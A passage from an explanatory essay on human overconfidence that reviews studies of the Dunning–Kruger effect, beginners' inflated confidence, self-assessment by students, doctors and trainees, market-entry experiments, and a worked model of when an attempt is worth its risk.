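People who knew less were again less confident (the correlation between knowledge and metacognitive bias was 0.26). They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because they gave low confidence ratings to both. The test was not suitable for calculating metacognitive efficiency, so it cannot show whether they failed to use information they had.

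The researchers also measured scepticism about Covid-19 vaccines and official advice. More sceptical people knew somewhat less on average, and were also slightly less confident in their answers (correlation −0.12). Only 4% of participants scored on the sceptical side of the scale, so the result may not apply to committed opponents of vaccines.

This seems to conflict with Dunning's example of the Americans who claimed to know as much as doctors about autism. But people can think highly of their knowledge in general while doubting particular answers, as the hospital visitors did when they rated themselves seven out of ten.

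The same thing can happen on an ordinary test. Sam knows exactly which of his answers are guesses, but he will overestimate his score if he is too optimistic about them, like the student with three unsure answers on the ten-question quiz. Rating each answer would show that he knows which ones are guesses, but it wouldn't prevent the overestimate.

### Do low performers trust their own estimates?

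Researchers have also asked students how much they trust their estimates of their own scores. Psychologists call this a second-order judgement, because it is a judgement about a judgement. A student might say she expects 70 out of 100 but is not at all sure.

Miller and Geraci (2011), in *Unskilled but Aware*, asked students to predict their exam results and rate their confidence in those predictions. Weaker students overestimated their results more but were less confident in their predictions. Miller and Geraci concluded that these students may be partly aware of how poorly they judge their own knowledge.

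But weak students might give low confidence ratings to all their estimates, including the accurate ones. To show awareness, they would have to trust their bad estimates less than their good ones. According to Coutinho and colleagues, a reanalysis of another study found that low performers' trust in their estimates did not vary significantly with accuracy.

Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2020), in *Metacognitive awareness as measured by second-order judgements*, tested whether students whose grade estimates were less accurate also trusted those estimates less. They asked 251 Dutch university students and 302 secondary school students to estimate their grades after taking an exam. University students whose estimates were further off trusted them slightly less (a correlation of −0.20). The school students showed no clear link in French, German or mathematics.

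Unlike Miller and Geraci, Nederhand and colleagues found that weak and strong students trusted their estimates equally. However, their university students did not show the usual pattern of weak students making larger errors. The bottom quarter's estimates were off by 0.79 points on a ten-point grading scale and the top quarter's by 1.70, so the weak students had no special reason to distrust theirs.

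Coutinho and colleagues found the usual pattern among 653 first-year students in the United Arab Emirates. After a twenty-question quiz, the students estimated their score out of 100 and rated how confident they were in that estimate from 1 to 5.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Average size of error | Trust in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 46.9 | 71.0 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| Top quarter | 88.8 | 86.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

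The bottom quarter of students trusted their estimates less than the top quarter did, as in Miller and Geraci's study. But within the bottom quarter, students whose estimates were further off trusted them more, while in the top quarter such students trusted them less. Coutinho and colleagues take this as support for the dual-burden account, since only the strong students seemed to sense when their estimates were wrong.

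A simpler explanation is that students who feel good about a test both give higher estimates of their scores and trust those estimates more. In every quarter of the class, students who gave higher estimates did trust them more. Suppose two weak students both score 47, and one guesses 65 and the other 80. The student who guesses 80 would be more confident and further off. If two strong students both score 89, and one guesses 75 and the other 88, the student who guesses 88 would be more confident but closer. Greater trust would then go with larger errors among weak students and smaller errors among strong ones, even if both groups had equal insight.

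The results for the rest of the class fit this explanation. In the second quarter, where students overestimated their scores by 12.7 points on average, those whose estimates were further off again trusted them more. In the third quarter, where the average overestimate was only 5.9 points, the size of students' errors had no clear link to how much they trusted their estimates.

The weak students' lower trust still suggests that many were making a hopeful guess rather than stating a firm belief. But their trust was only 0.7 of a point lower on a five-point scale, although their estimates were off by more than three times as much. The scale has no units, like the confidence ratings for the shape puzzles, so we cannot tell whether they doubted themselves enough.

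## Are beginners more overconfident than people with no experience?

In many areas, people with a little experience are probably more overconfident than people with none, because confidence can grow faster than skill when someone starts to learn. But the evidence comes from a few experiments and surveys, and people with no experience are sometimes overconfident too.

Most of the studies described so far compared high and low scorers on a test, rather than following people as they learned. A low scorer may have a lot of experience, as the clay-pigeon shooters did.

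A learner can become more overconfident while improving. Suppose a new birdwatcher correctly identifies 20% of the birds she sees and thinks she gets 20% right. A month later, she gets 40% right but thinks she gets 70% right. Her overconfidence has risen from zero to 30 percentage points.

### The curve with the early peak

Many people know the Dunning–Kruger effect from a graph of confidence against knowledge. Confidence rises steeply to "Mount Stupid", drops into a "Valley of Despair" and then climbs slowly.

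This graph does not come from the 1999 paper. Kruger and Dunning's charts compare different groups of students rather than following the same students over time, and the self-ratings have no early peak. Learning and the Brain's *Unbearable Irony* describes looking up the paper, expecting to find the famous curve, and finding a different chart.

The curve also has no fixed shape. *Fake Graph* (2020), a post on Jerz's Literacy Weblog, describes a search for a clean copy that turned up many versions, some with a sharp spike and others with a rounded hill. A page on meme.com, *Dunning Kruger Effect*, credits the "Mt. Stupid" graph to a 2014 blog by Joseph Paris, but this is weak evidence of its origin. The idea has since reached official safety advice, such as the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Flying near Mount Stupid*.

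### Diagnosing zombies

Dunning later studied how confidence changes as people learn. *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports six studies, four of which had people learn a new skill from scratch. In one task, participants diagnosed "zombie diseases" from patients' symptoms. The diseases were fictional, so nobody could know about them beforehand. Participants had to work out which symptoms mattered by diagnosing one patient after another and being told each time whether they were right. The symptoms were imperfect clues, so even a good method would sometimes give a wrong answer.

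The participants were appropriately cautious at first, according to an essay that Dunning co-wrote, quoted in Hot Air's *Skeptics say do your own research, it's not that simple* (2022). After only a few correct diagnoses, their confidence rose far above their accuracy. They then made more mistakes, and their confidence levelled off while their accuracy slowly improved. Sanchez and Dunning call the early surge in confidence a "beginner's bubble".

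The result differs from the popular curve in two ways. Confidence started low and surged only after a few trials. It then leveled off before rising again, rather than collapsing into a "valley of despair" in which people know more than before but feel hopeless.

Sanchez and Dunning traced the bubble to theories that participants formed after very few cases. We can see why such theories are often wrong with some arithmetic. Suppose there are two equally common diseases and six symptoms that have nothing to do with either. Each symptom appears in half of all patients. The chance that a particular symptom is present in every patient with the first disease and absent in every patient with the second is

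(1/2)ⁿ

after *n* patients. After three patients this is one in eight, but the learner is looking at six symptoms. The chance that at least one of them fits perfectly is 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55%. She therefore has a better than even chance of finding a rule that has worked every time and is worthless. After ten patients the chance is below 1%, so most of these rules will have failed by then.

A learner who has found a false rule feels that she understands the task, as Maya did with her rule about "and I". Here, feedback eventually exposes the rule because every patient is a test of it.

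People can also arrive at a false rule by applying something true to the wrong question. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), an edited talk and conversation, gives the example of asking Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. People are about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% correctly say winter, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among the four seasons. Most say summer, presumably because they know things get hotter as they get closer to a fire.

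### Young adults and money

The other two studies in the 2018 paper used surveys of financial literacy. Financial knowledge rose slowly and steadily with age. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply among young adults, levelled off among older ones and rose again late in life.

Sanchez and Dunning see this as a real-world parallel to the laboratory results. The parallel is weak because the surveys compared people of different ages, so some of the differences may be between generations. Age is also a rough substitute for experience. A 25-year-old may feel better informed than a 19-year-old because she now earns a salary and pays her own rent, regardless of what she has learned about interest rates. The laboratory studies are better evidence that a little experience causes the surge.

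### A course and a video

In a study that Dunning describes in the same talk, researchers asked students in two college classes whether they were familiar with psychology and law concepts that the researchers had made up. One class then took a course on psychology and law, and by the end of the semester 83% of its students claimed some knowledge of the invented concepts, far more than in the other class. Some of the difference remained two years later.

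Unlike the surveys, this study followed people as they learned and had a comparison group. The students may have confused the invented terms with real ones they had half forgotten, an easy mistake after a semester of new vocabulary. Someone who has never taken the course has no such terms to confuse them with. A course can therefore give people real knowledge and also make it harder for them to see where that knowledge ends.

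Confidence can grow without practice. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* (2022) describes an experiment in which people rated how confident they were that they could land a small plane in an emergency. Watching a three-minute video of a pilot landing a plane made them more confident. They had no feedback and no cases from which to build a theory, so false theories cannot be the only cause of early overconfidence. Many people had some confidence that they could land the plane safely, so complete novices are not always humble.

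Beginners may also become overconfident because the first steps of learning are often the easiest. Omnicuris, a medical education website, describes a 2026 study by Cate and colleagues in which people who began with easier material rated themselves too highly. They seem to have taken that ease as a sign of skill. Most courses start with easy material for good reasons, so this overconfidence could be hard to avoid.

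### Five minutes with a symptom sheet

In the most detailed recent test, *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) asked 86 students at an American college to diagnose patients with real diseases such as measles, mumps and meningitis. The students saw each patient's symptoms in three stages. At every stage they picked one of four diseases and stated their confidence, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%.

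Hong and colleagues randomly divided the students into three groups. One group got no help. Another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes before starting. The last group could consult the sheet throughout. After six patients, the students diagnosed six more, but now they could choose whether to see the later symptoms.

These are the average gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, and how often students asked for more symptoms:

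| Group | Overconfidence, first six patients | Overconfidence, next six | Asked for more after stage 1 | Asked for more after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 16 | 19 | 60% | 45% |
| Sheet for five minutes | 33 | 31 | 42% | 33% |
| Sheet throughout | 6 | 12 | 60% | 61% |

The students who had briefly studied the sheet were clearly the most overconfident and the least curious. For the first six patients, they were about 16 points more overconfident than the students with no sheet. However, 9 of those points came from less accurate diagnoses, and only about 7 from higher confidence. For the next six patients, the groups were about equally accurate, so the difference came mainly from confidence.

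The results do not quite show that overconfidence rises with a little knowledge and falls with a lot, because the comparison is really between reading something once and being able to look it up. The students who kept the sheet were less confident than those who never had it, but no more accurate, perhaps because they could keep checking the sheet and seeing that a cough can mean many things.

Nor did the lack of curiosity do much harm. When everyone had to see all the symptoms, the later ones did not reliably improve the diagnoses, so students who skipped them probably lost little. With real patients, the later symptoms might be the ones that distinguish meningitis from flu. (Hong and colleagues also registered their hypotheses only after they had analysed the data, which makes it harder to know how many other analyses they might have tried.)

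The study qualifies the 2018 finding. Students who got no sheet were already overconfident by 16 points, whereas people facing zombie diseases started out cautious. This is probably because everyone has had a cold and heard of measles, so the students began the experiment as beginners, with the minimum of apparent knowledge that people seem to need before they can overrate themselves. Complete novices may be quite rare in everyday life.

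### Middling knowledge of science

Other researchers have looked for the same bulge in overconfidence by comparing people with different amounts of knowledge. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (Lackner and colleagues, 2023) analysed four large surveys spanning 30 years and found that overconfidence about science was greatest among people with middling knowledge. *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (2024), a commentary on this work, explains that these people also had the most negative attitudes towards scientists.

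Lackner and colleagues measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer when they could have said "I don't know", because the surveys did not ask people how much they thought they knew. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) used the same idea and analysed 34 countries separately. Confidence grew faster than knowledge in every country. People with the least knowledge gave few wrong answers because they often said they did not know.

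This measure usefully records what people do instead of how they describe themselves, but it can also create a peak in overconfidence at middling knowledge. Many science surveys use true-or-false questions. Suppose Tom and Una don't know the answer to any of twelve such questions. Tom says "don't know" every time, so he gets none right and none wrong. Una guesses every time and gets about six right and six wrong. Tom scores as having no knowledge and no overconfidence, while Una scores as having middling knowledge and a lot of overconfidence. Yet the only difference between them is that Una is more willing to guess.

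If some people are more willing to guess than others, some of the peak will appear even if willingness to guess has nothing to do with knowledge. Researchers can check for this by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, which would put Una back at about zero. LIP, the Portuguese physics laboratory where some of the researchers work, cautions that the measure might not work for other subjects or for tests with heavy penalties for wrong answers, and that the study does not show what causes what.

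The results differ when people rate their own knowledge. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, Light and colleagues (2022) found that the strongest opponents of the scientific consensus knew the least and rated their knowledge the highest. Among the hospital visitors who took the Covid-19 quiz, the gap between self-rating and score was also largest for the lowest scorers. Someone who would call herself well informed may still answer "don't know" when asked whether electrons are smaller than atoms.

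Confidence in individual answers can rise quickly too. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023), 756 people judged twelve claims about vaccine efficacy and *p* values. Those who got fewer than two right had fairly low confidence, but those who got seven right already had an average confidence of 80 out of 100.

None of these surveys followed people as they learned. Someone with a middling score may be a beginner, or may have studied science decades ago and forgotten much of it. The surveys therefore support the beginner's bubble only indirectly.

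### The novice and the person with a little training

Studies that compare career stages often find the most overconfidence in the least trained group, which doesn't necessarily contradict the idea of a bubble. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026), medical students were more overconfident about diagnosing skin conditions than residents or qualified dermatologists were. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* discusses a 2025 study of chess players, which found that stronger players estimated their ability more accurately. Medical students already have some training, and weak chess players have usually played many games. Neither study included people who were new to the subject, so the least trained group could have been in the middle of the bubble.

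Confidence after a short course can also be misleading. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects* (2026) cites a study of primary care doctors who practised joint injections in a simulation. Those who felt more confident afterwards did slightly worse with real patients (a correlation of −0.25). All the doctors had the training, so the result does not show that it made anyone overconfident, but it suggests that a supervisor should not choose the most confident trainee to go first.

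People with a little training are probably more likely than complete novices to attempt too much, and this could be true even if both were equally overconfident. Suppose a repair is worth attempting only with at least a 60% chance of success. A novice has a 10% chance but thinks it is 40%, so she calls an electrician. Her neighbour, who has taken a weekend course, has a 40% chance but thinks it is 70%, so he tries the repair himself. Both overestimate their chances by 30 percentage points, but only the neighbour attempts a repair he should have left to an electrician.

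Someone with no training might fail at a task nine times in ten but choose not to try it, while a beginner with some training might fail six times in ten and try it anyway. Training can therefore make each attempt safer but also lead people to attempt more tasks they should leave to someone else.

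## Do people who overrate their skill take on tasks beyond them?

Some people who overrate their skill take on tasks beyond them, and this would happen even if people were not overconfident on average. But in experiments, weak performers often stay out of contests they expect to lose. In medicine and other fields where failure is serious, researchers have mostly compared people's self-ratings with their measured skill. They have rarely recorded what people chose to attempt or whether anyone came to harm.

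### A thousand people and one hard job

Suppose a mountain rescue team asks a town of 1,000 people for volunteers. The average skill in the town is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The job needs a skill of at least 1.5, which 67 people have. Each person judges their own skill by this rule:

self-estimate = skill + noise

The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, so the town as a whole is not overconfident. People take their self-estimates at face value, and everyone with an estimate above 1.5 volunteers.

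About 144 people volunteer, and 100 of them are not good enough. Far more people have a skill somewhat below the required 1.5 than above it, so even if errors in self-assessment are unbiased, more people wrongly think they are good enough than wrongly think they are not.

The volunteers overrate their skill by 1.1 on average, and everyone else underrates theirs by 0.2. A researcher who surveyed only the volunteers would conclude that people are badly overconfident.

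But the volunteers who fall short have an average skill of 0.7, which is better than about three quarters of the town. Only about ten of the 100 are below average, and only one is from the bottom quarter. Skilled people fall short because the job is so demanding. If it needed a skill of only −0.5, everyone who fell short would come from the bottom third.

The numbers depend on how well people know themselves and how cautious they are:

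| | Volunteers | Able volunteers | Volunteers who fall short | Able people who stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 144 | 44 | 100 | 23 |
| Twice as much noise | 251 | 39 | 212 | 28 |
| Everyone's estimate lowered by 0.5 | 79 | 32 | 47 | 35 |
| People allow for their own error | 17 | 11 | 6 | 56 |

The second row is probably the most realistic. With that much noise, self-estimates correlate with skill at 0.45, about the same as the correlation between guesses and performance in the shape-puzzle study by McIntosh and colleagues. About 22 people from the bottom quarter volunteer instead of one. In the third row, people are underconfident on average, but most of the volunteers still fall short.

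In the last row, people know that their self-estimates are noisy and that most people are near the average. They therefore blend the two, as Nora did after her quiz. Skill and noise vary equally here, so each gets a weight of one half:

best guess at skill = ½ × 0 + ½ × self-estimate

A person now needs a self-estimate above 3 to think she is more likely than not to be good enough. Only six volunteers fall short, but the team gets 11 able people instead of 44. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens when a rescuer fails.

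The economist Van den Steen (2004) showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that people who try to pick the option most likely to succeed tend to pick one that they have overrated. Suppose a builder, Priya, can bid for one of three jobs and has a 60% chance of doing each one well. She thinks her chances are 50%, 60% and 70%. Her guesses are right on average, but she bids for the third job, where she overestimates her chances by ten percentage points.

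Van den Steen also found that this leads people to blame their failures on outside causes but credit their successes to their own choice. If Priya thinks she chose a job that suited her, bad luck will seem to her a good explanation when the job goes wrong.

### New businesses

In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia applied the same argument to people who start businesses. In their model, founders succeed only if their skill exceeds a threshold, and they enter the market only if they expect to earn more than the cost of entry. The researchers simulated 50,000 groups of 100 potential founders for each set of conditions.

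In the toughest market, only the top 16% of people had enough skill to succeed. When people's self-estimates were unrelated to their skill, 0.1% entered and 84% of those failed. When self-estimates and skill had a correlation of 0.9, 6.7% entered and 8% of those failed. Better self-knowledge brought more people into this market because skilled people now had good reason to try.

Some founders failed even when people underrated themselves by 0.9 standard deviations on average. With a correlation of 0.5, 22% of those who entered the toughest market were not skilled enough for it.

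Surveys of founders are hard to interpret because people who think they would probably fail mostly don't start a business, so the surveys leave them out. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a 1988 survey in which Cooper and colleagues asked 2,994 entrepreneurs about their chances of success. Of these, 81% put their chances at 70% or higher, and a third were certain they would succeed.

How overoptimistic the founders look also depends on what counts as failure. According to one estimate, 75% of new businesses do not survive more than five years. According to another, about half close within four years, but the owners consider only about two thirds of those closures failures, so about a third of all new businesses fail. A founder who gives herself a 70% chance of success looks far too optimistic by the first estimate and about right by the second. The founders who were certain of success were overconfident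 by either estimate.

A better sign of bias is that only 39% of the same founders thought a business like theirs had at least a 70% chance of success. About twice as many gave their own business those odds. Some may have had good reasons to expect to do better than others in their field, but a gap this large is hard to explain if they all judged sensibly.

Hogarth and Karelaia point out that failed founders will usually look more overconfident than successful ones, even if nobody is biased. In a hard market, every founder who fails for lack of skill must have overrated her skill, or she would not have entered. So once we know that she failed, we learn little from finding that she was overconfident.

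### Betting on one's own skill

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers see the people who stay out as well as those who enter. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had groups of participants decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. High-ranked entrants earned the most, and those who failed lost money. In some rounds the researchers ranked entrants at random, and in others by their scores on a skill test taken after all the choices. Participants knew which method would apply before they decided.

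More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Most participants had accurately predicted how many would enter, but they expected to make money themselves while the other entrants lost it.

In some sessions, the participants had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. According to Collins in *Overconfidence*, Camerer and Lovallo attribute these participants' behaviour to reference group neglect. For example, a good quiz player who signs up for a quiz contest may forget that the others who signed up are good at quizzes too.

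Hogarth and Karelaia object that more people might enter the skill rounds even if they aren't overconfident. Nobody has reason to expect a high rank when the ranking is random, but when it depends on skill, people have some idea of whether they are good at the test. Those who think they are good have a reason to enter, which can raise the total number of entrants in a small market.

This is a fair objection to measuring overconfidence by the number of entrants, but it explains less well why entrants expected the others to lose money. Someone with good evidence of her own skill could reasonably expect that, but if the entrants lose money as a group, they cannot all be right to expect a profit.

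Grieco and Hogarth suggest another explanation, that people like uncertain bets on subjects they feel competent in. A football fan might rather bet on a match than on a coin toss, even if she thinks the odds are the same. In their experiment, this preference explained excess entry, and overconfidence played no role. If they are right, some people take on risky tasks because they enjoy relying on their own judgement, and showing them how skilled they really are might not stop them.

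Founders may also give little thought to their rivals. Moore, Oesch and Zietsma studied entrepreneurs, professionals who had considered starting a firm but had not, and people in a market-entry experiment in *What competition?*. All three groups based their decisions mainly on how capable they thought they were, and much less on how good their rivals might be. This can keep capable people out of a market as well as draw weak ones in.

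### Staying out of hard contests

If people ignore how hard a task is for everyone else, we would expect them to avoid hard contests. *Overconfidence and underconfidence* (Moore and Cain, 2007) found that too many people entered contests on easy tasks and too few entered on hard ones. This fits the example of Nora, who wrongly thought she was above average on the easy quiz and below average on the hard one.

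Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, tested this with 160 people, who took an easy quiz and a hard quiz of ten questions each. They averaged 7.0 on the easy quiz and 3.6 on the hard one. In groups of 40, each person then chose which quiz to compete on. One contest had a $90 prize and the other $45. In each contest, the lowest-ranked entrant got one lottery ticket, the next got two, and so on, and the researchers drew one ticket to decide the winner.

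Of the 160 people, 107 chose the easy contest. The share was 70% when the easy contest had the larger prize and 64% when it had the smaller one. Entrants could expect to win an average of $2.52 in the easy contest and $5.09 in the hard one. Of the 107 who chose the easy contest, 74 would have had better prospects in the hard one. Participants had expected the easy contest to be popular, predicting on average that 59% of people would choose it.

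In this experiment, people lost money by avoiding a hard task. If overconfident people always sought out tasks beyond them, we would expect the opposite.

The first experiment forced everyone to compete, so the researchers ran a second one with another 160 people. This time, participants could stay out of both contests and take a 10% chance of winning $15. The hard quiz was also harder than before, and people got an average of only 1.9 questions right. These are the results for the hard quiz, grouped by what people chose:

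| Choice | People | Actual score | Guess at own score | Guess at average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contest | 103 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Hard contest | 33 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Neither | 24 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The people who chose the hard contest were the best at the hard quiz. They also overestimated their scores the most, by about 3.0 questions, compared with 2.1 for those who chose the easy contest and 2.2 for those who stayed out. People who choose hard tasks can therefore be both more skilled and more overconfident than others, as the volunteers in the rescue team example were compared with the rest of the town.

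The people who stayed out had the lowest scores on both quizzes and thought they were below average on both. Like everyone else, they greatly overestimated their score on the hard quiz, but this did not lead them to compete on it. People's choices depended on how they thought they compared with others. Cain and colleagues found that the difference between people's guesses about their rank on the two quizzes helped predict which contest they would enter, while the difference between their guesses about their scores did not.

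The groups who chose the hard contest or stayed out were small. Half of the participants gave their guesses after choosing, so some may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choice. The other half had to think about everyone's scores before choosing, but about 65% chose the easy contest in both halves.

These results may not apply outside contests. Moore and Healy found that people on hard tasks tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. In a quiz contest, thinking they are worse than others keeps them out. But someone who overestimates how well she can rewire her house may go ahead even if she knows that most electricians would do it better. Hard tasks may therefore attract too few people when the best performer wins, and too many when anyone can try and success doesn't depend on beating others.

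### Doctors' ratings of themselves

In medicine, attempting too much can do serious harm, but most of the evidence is about how clinicians rate themselves rather than which tasks they take on. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared clinicians' self-ratings with tests, observations or other people's ratings. In 13 of the 20 comparisons, self-ratings had little or no relationship to measured performance, or an inverse one. In the other seven, people who rated themselves higher tended to do better.

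In one of several studies of trainees, 30 Australian doctors in their first year after graduating rated their confidence in routine procedures and then took a seven-part practical test. Their scores were significantly lower than their self-ratings on every part. But the doctors rated their confidence on a four-point scale and observers scored the test with a checklist, so we cannot tell exactly how far their confidence exceeded their skill. Davis and colleagues criticise the studies for comparing such different scales.

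In a larger study, 311 American family medicine residents predicted their exam scores. Their predictions were only weakly related to their results, and the bottom quarter predicted their scores poorly. This is the Dunning–Kruger pattern again, and the same statistical problems apply.

Some doctors' views of their own skill were partly accurate. Researchers asked 414 specialists to interpret photographs and descriptions of possible child sexual abuse. As a group, those who considered themselves skilled agreed with an expert panel on all seven cases, while the others agreed on five. However, the self-described experts varied widely. A hospital that sent such cases to doctors who called themselves skilled would do better than one that chose doctors at random, but it would still send some cases to doctors who lacked the skill to interpret them.

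All of these studies measured self-ratings. None shows that a doctor who overrated her skill took on a procedure she should have left to someone else, or that a patient was worse off as a result. Even the joint-injection study, in which more confident clinicians performed slightly worse, tested their technique on a simulated knee.

*Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites another well-known result that is closer to real practice, from a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead. When doctors were 88% confident that a patient had pneumonia, they were right only 20% of the time. This measures confidence in a diagnosis, and the doctors did not choose to see patients beyond their ability. It also does not show that patients were harmed. A doctor who suspects pneumonia can order an X-ray, so wrongly suspecting it may do little harm, while missing a real case could do much more.

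### Trainees who misjudge themselves in both directions

Newer research on surgery and similar procedures suggests that beginners' self-ratings are very noisy, but not always too high. *Accuracy of self-assessment in gastrointestinal endoscopy* (Scaffidi, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies of doctors who examine the gut with a camera on a flexible tube. The review combined data from three of these to calculate limits of agreement, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences between self-ratings and other people's ratings.

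| Experience | Limits of agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Novice | −45 to +35 |
| Intermediate | −55 to +47 |
| Expert | −14 to +21 |

Experts rated themselves much more accurately than novices and intermediates did. But the ranges for novices and intermediates extend almost as far above zero as below it, so both underrating and overrating were common among these doctors. Scaffidi and colleagues advise novices and intermediates not to rely on self-assessment alone.

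*Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program*, a small study of veterinary surgeons in training, also found that trainees rated their own work sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Their ratings agreed poorly with experts' ratings, but the difference between the two sets was not statistically significant. Residents agreed with the experts somewhat more than interns did, but still only modestly.

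If trainees picked their own procedures, errors like these could lead many of them to attempt operations beyond their ability, even though the group as a whole was not overconfident. The errors would also keep some capable trainees from trying. But supervisors and licensing rules often limit what trainees may do, so a trainee who greatly overrates her skill may never get to act on that belief. A trainee who underrates herself may also operate because her supervisor tells her to.

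*Using self-rated examinations to ensure competence in laparoscopy* describes a course in keyhole surgery at a simulation centre in Copenhagen, where trainees scored their own attempts at a practical test and decided when they had passed. An independent rater later scored videos of the tests without knowing the trainees' scores. Among the 28 trainees who completed the study, the average self-rated score was 451 and the average independent score was 455. Agreement between the two sets of scores was high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

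These trainees were not experts, but they judged themselves very well. The test probably helped, because scoring an attempt on a standard exercise is much easier than answering a general question such as "How good are you at keyhole surgery?" They also knew what the test required. A surgeon deciding whether she can manage an unusual operation has no such test, so this result may not apply to the decisions that matter most.

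### Traders, founders and money lost

Data on outcomes is easier to find in finance, because everyone keeps a record of the money, but much of the evidence there is still about confidence alone. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* describes a study in which finance chiefs at large American companies gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the annual return on the stock market. The ranges contained the actual return only 33% of the time. The finance chiefs were much too certain, but this does not show that they took on projects they could not handle.

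Hogarth and Karelaia describe a study in which Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues tested how prone financial traders were to an illusion of control, the belief that they could influence things that actually depended on chance. Traders who were less prone to it earned more performance-related pay. However, the researchers did not measure whether traders who were more prone to the illusion chose harder trades. Those traders may have chosen the same trades as the others and managed them worse.

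Another study found that countries where people were more confident in their ability to start a business had more new businesses, but that fewer of those businesses survived. The study covers both the decision to start a business and whether the business failed, but it compares countries rather than people, so the failures in a confident country might be the businesses of its less confident founders. The researchers also measured confidence, not overconfidence, so they could not tell whether the founders were wrong about their skill.

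The same data might mean that confidence leads more people to try, including more who are only just good enough. In Hogarth and Karelaia's simulations, making everyone more confident increased both the number of entrants and their failure rate, but it also reduced the share of those staying out who would have succeeded. In the toughest market, moving from extreme underconfidence to extreme overconfidence lowered that share from 15.8% to 12.8%, a benefit that a count of failed businesses would not show.

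### Pilots and skiers

Evidence about confidence in flying and mountain travel can easily fall short of showing that confidence leads to dangerous choices, even though these activities seem ideal for testing whether overconfident people take on too much. People often decide for themselves whether to go, and a mistake can kill them.

In the experiment with the landing video, people became more confident that they could land a plane. But the study only measured how they rated their own ability, so it provides little evidence about when people choose to fly. A person alone in a cockpit with an unconscious pilot would also have to try to land whether or not she felt confident. New Zealand's aviation authority gives pilots sensible advice about "Mount Stupid", but this is a warning and not a measurement of what pilots do.

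Accident reports alone cannot fill this gap, because they leave out people who made the same decision and came home safely. Suppose that in ten reports of avalanche accidents, eight of the skiers had been confident they could judge the slope. If 80% of all the skiers who crossed such slopes that winter were equally confident, then confident skiers were no more likely than others to have an accident.

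The investigator also knows how each trip ended. If a pilot flies into cloud and crashes, her decision looks like overconfidence. Nobody writes a report if she gets through safely, and she may take the flight as proof that she can do it again.

Experience also makes the comparison harder. A skilled skier may go out ten times as often as a beginner and choose steeper slopes, so she could have more accidents over a winter even if she judges each slope better. To separate skill, confidence and exposure to danger, researchers would have to ask skiers to rate themselves before they set out, test how well they judge slopes, and record which slopes they cross, where they turn back and who has an accident.

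## When does overconfidence cost more than caution?

Overconfidence can do more harm than caution when it leads people to attempt something where failure would be much worse than success would be good. If they had held back, they would have lost at most the benefit of succeeding. Caution is often the worse mistake when failure would do little harm or trying teaches a useful skill.

### The attempt threshold

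Suppose a task brings a gain *G* if it succeeds and a loss *L* if it fails, both compared with not trying. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

on average. This is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The fraction on the right is the attempt threshold, the chance of success above which trying is worth the risk.

Dev's washing machine has broken down. He thinks he has an 80% chance of repairing it, but his true chance is 40%. Success would save him $100 and failure would do $100 of damage, so trying is worthwhile only if his chance is above 50%. His overconfidence leads him to attempt the repair because he expects to gain $60 on average, when he would actually lose $20 on average.

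Then Dev's gas boiler breaks down. A repair would again save him $100, but a mistake would cost $9,900, so the threshold is 99%. Dev is just as overconfident about the boiler, but he still puts his chance of success below 99%, so he calls an engineer and his overconfidence does no harm.

If failure cost $25, the threshold would be 20%, and Dev should try whether his chance was 40% or 80%. With a gain of $100, his error leads him to the wrong choice only if the loss is between about $67 and $400.

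A small overestimate of one's chances can do more harm than a large one. Dev's neighbour Carla has a 90% chance of repairing her boiler but thinks it is 99.5%. She overestimates her chances by 9.5 percentage points, while Dev overestimates his by 40. But she is confident enough to try, and loses $900 on average. Someone who is completely certain of success will attempt any task, however bad failure would be.

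Doctors have a similar formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the original version by Pauker and Kassirer. If *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone who does not, the doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above

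*H* / (*B* + *H*)

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme examples of how sure doctors need to be before they treat. They may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly 100% sure a patient has cancer before they start chemotherapy.

This makes the doctors who were 88% confident of pneumonia and right 20% of the time look less alarming. If treating a real case did nine times as much good as treating a false one did harm, treatment would be worthwhile whenever the chance of pneumonia was above 10%, so it would be the right choice at both 20% and 88%. For a treatment as harsh as chemotherapy, the same error could be disastrous.

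### Losses people do not see or do not pay

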